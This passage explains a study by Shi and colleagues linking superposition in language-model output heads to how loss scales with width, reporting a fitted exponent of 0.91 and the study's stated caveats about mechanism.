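The researchers treated each token as a feature, so the model's vocabulary gave them a known list of features. The last matrix of a language model, its head, has one row for each token and turns the final hidden vector into a score for every token. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden vector has dimensions, so the rows have to overlap. The researchers measured the lengths and overlaps of these rows and concluded that the models store all their tokens in superposition. Token frequencies fell with rank as a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the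 toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.

Across the language models, the loss fell as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore reduces the part of the loss that follows this power law to about 53% of its previous value, compared with 50% for an exponent of exactly 1. The study's results also agree with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula from DeepMind that relates a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training data.

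The agreement is close for such a simple model, but it is indirect evidence about the cause, because an exponent near 1 could also arise for other reasons. The toy model is trained to reconstruct its input with low squared error, while a language model is trained to predict tokens. Wider language models usually also have more layers, so width may not be the only reason their loss falls. Overlap was measured only in the head, whereas the loss depends on the whole network.

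Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that the fits support an empirical connection "whose mechanism remains to be established". They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature frequencies.
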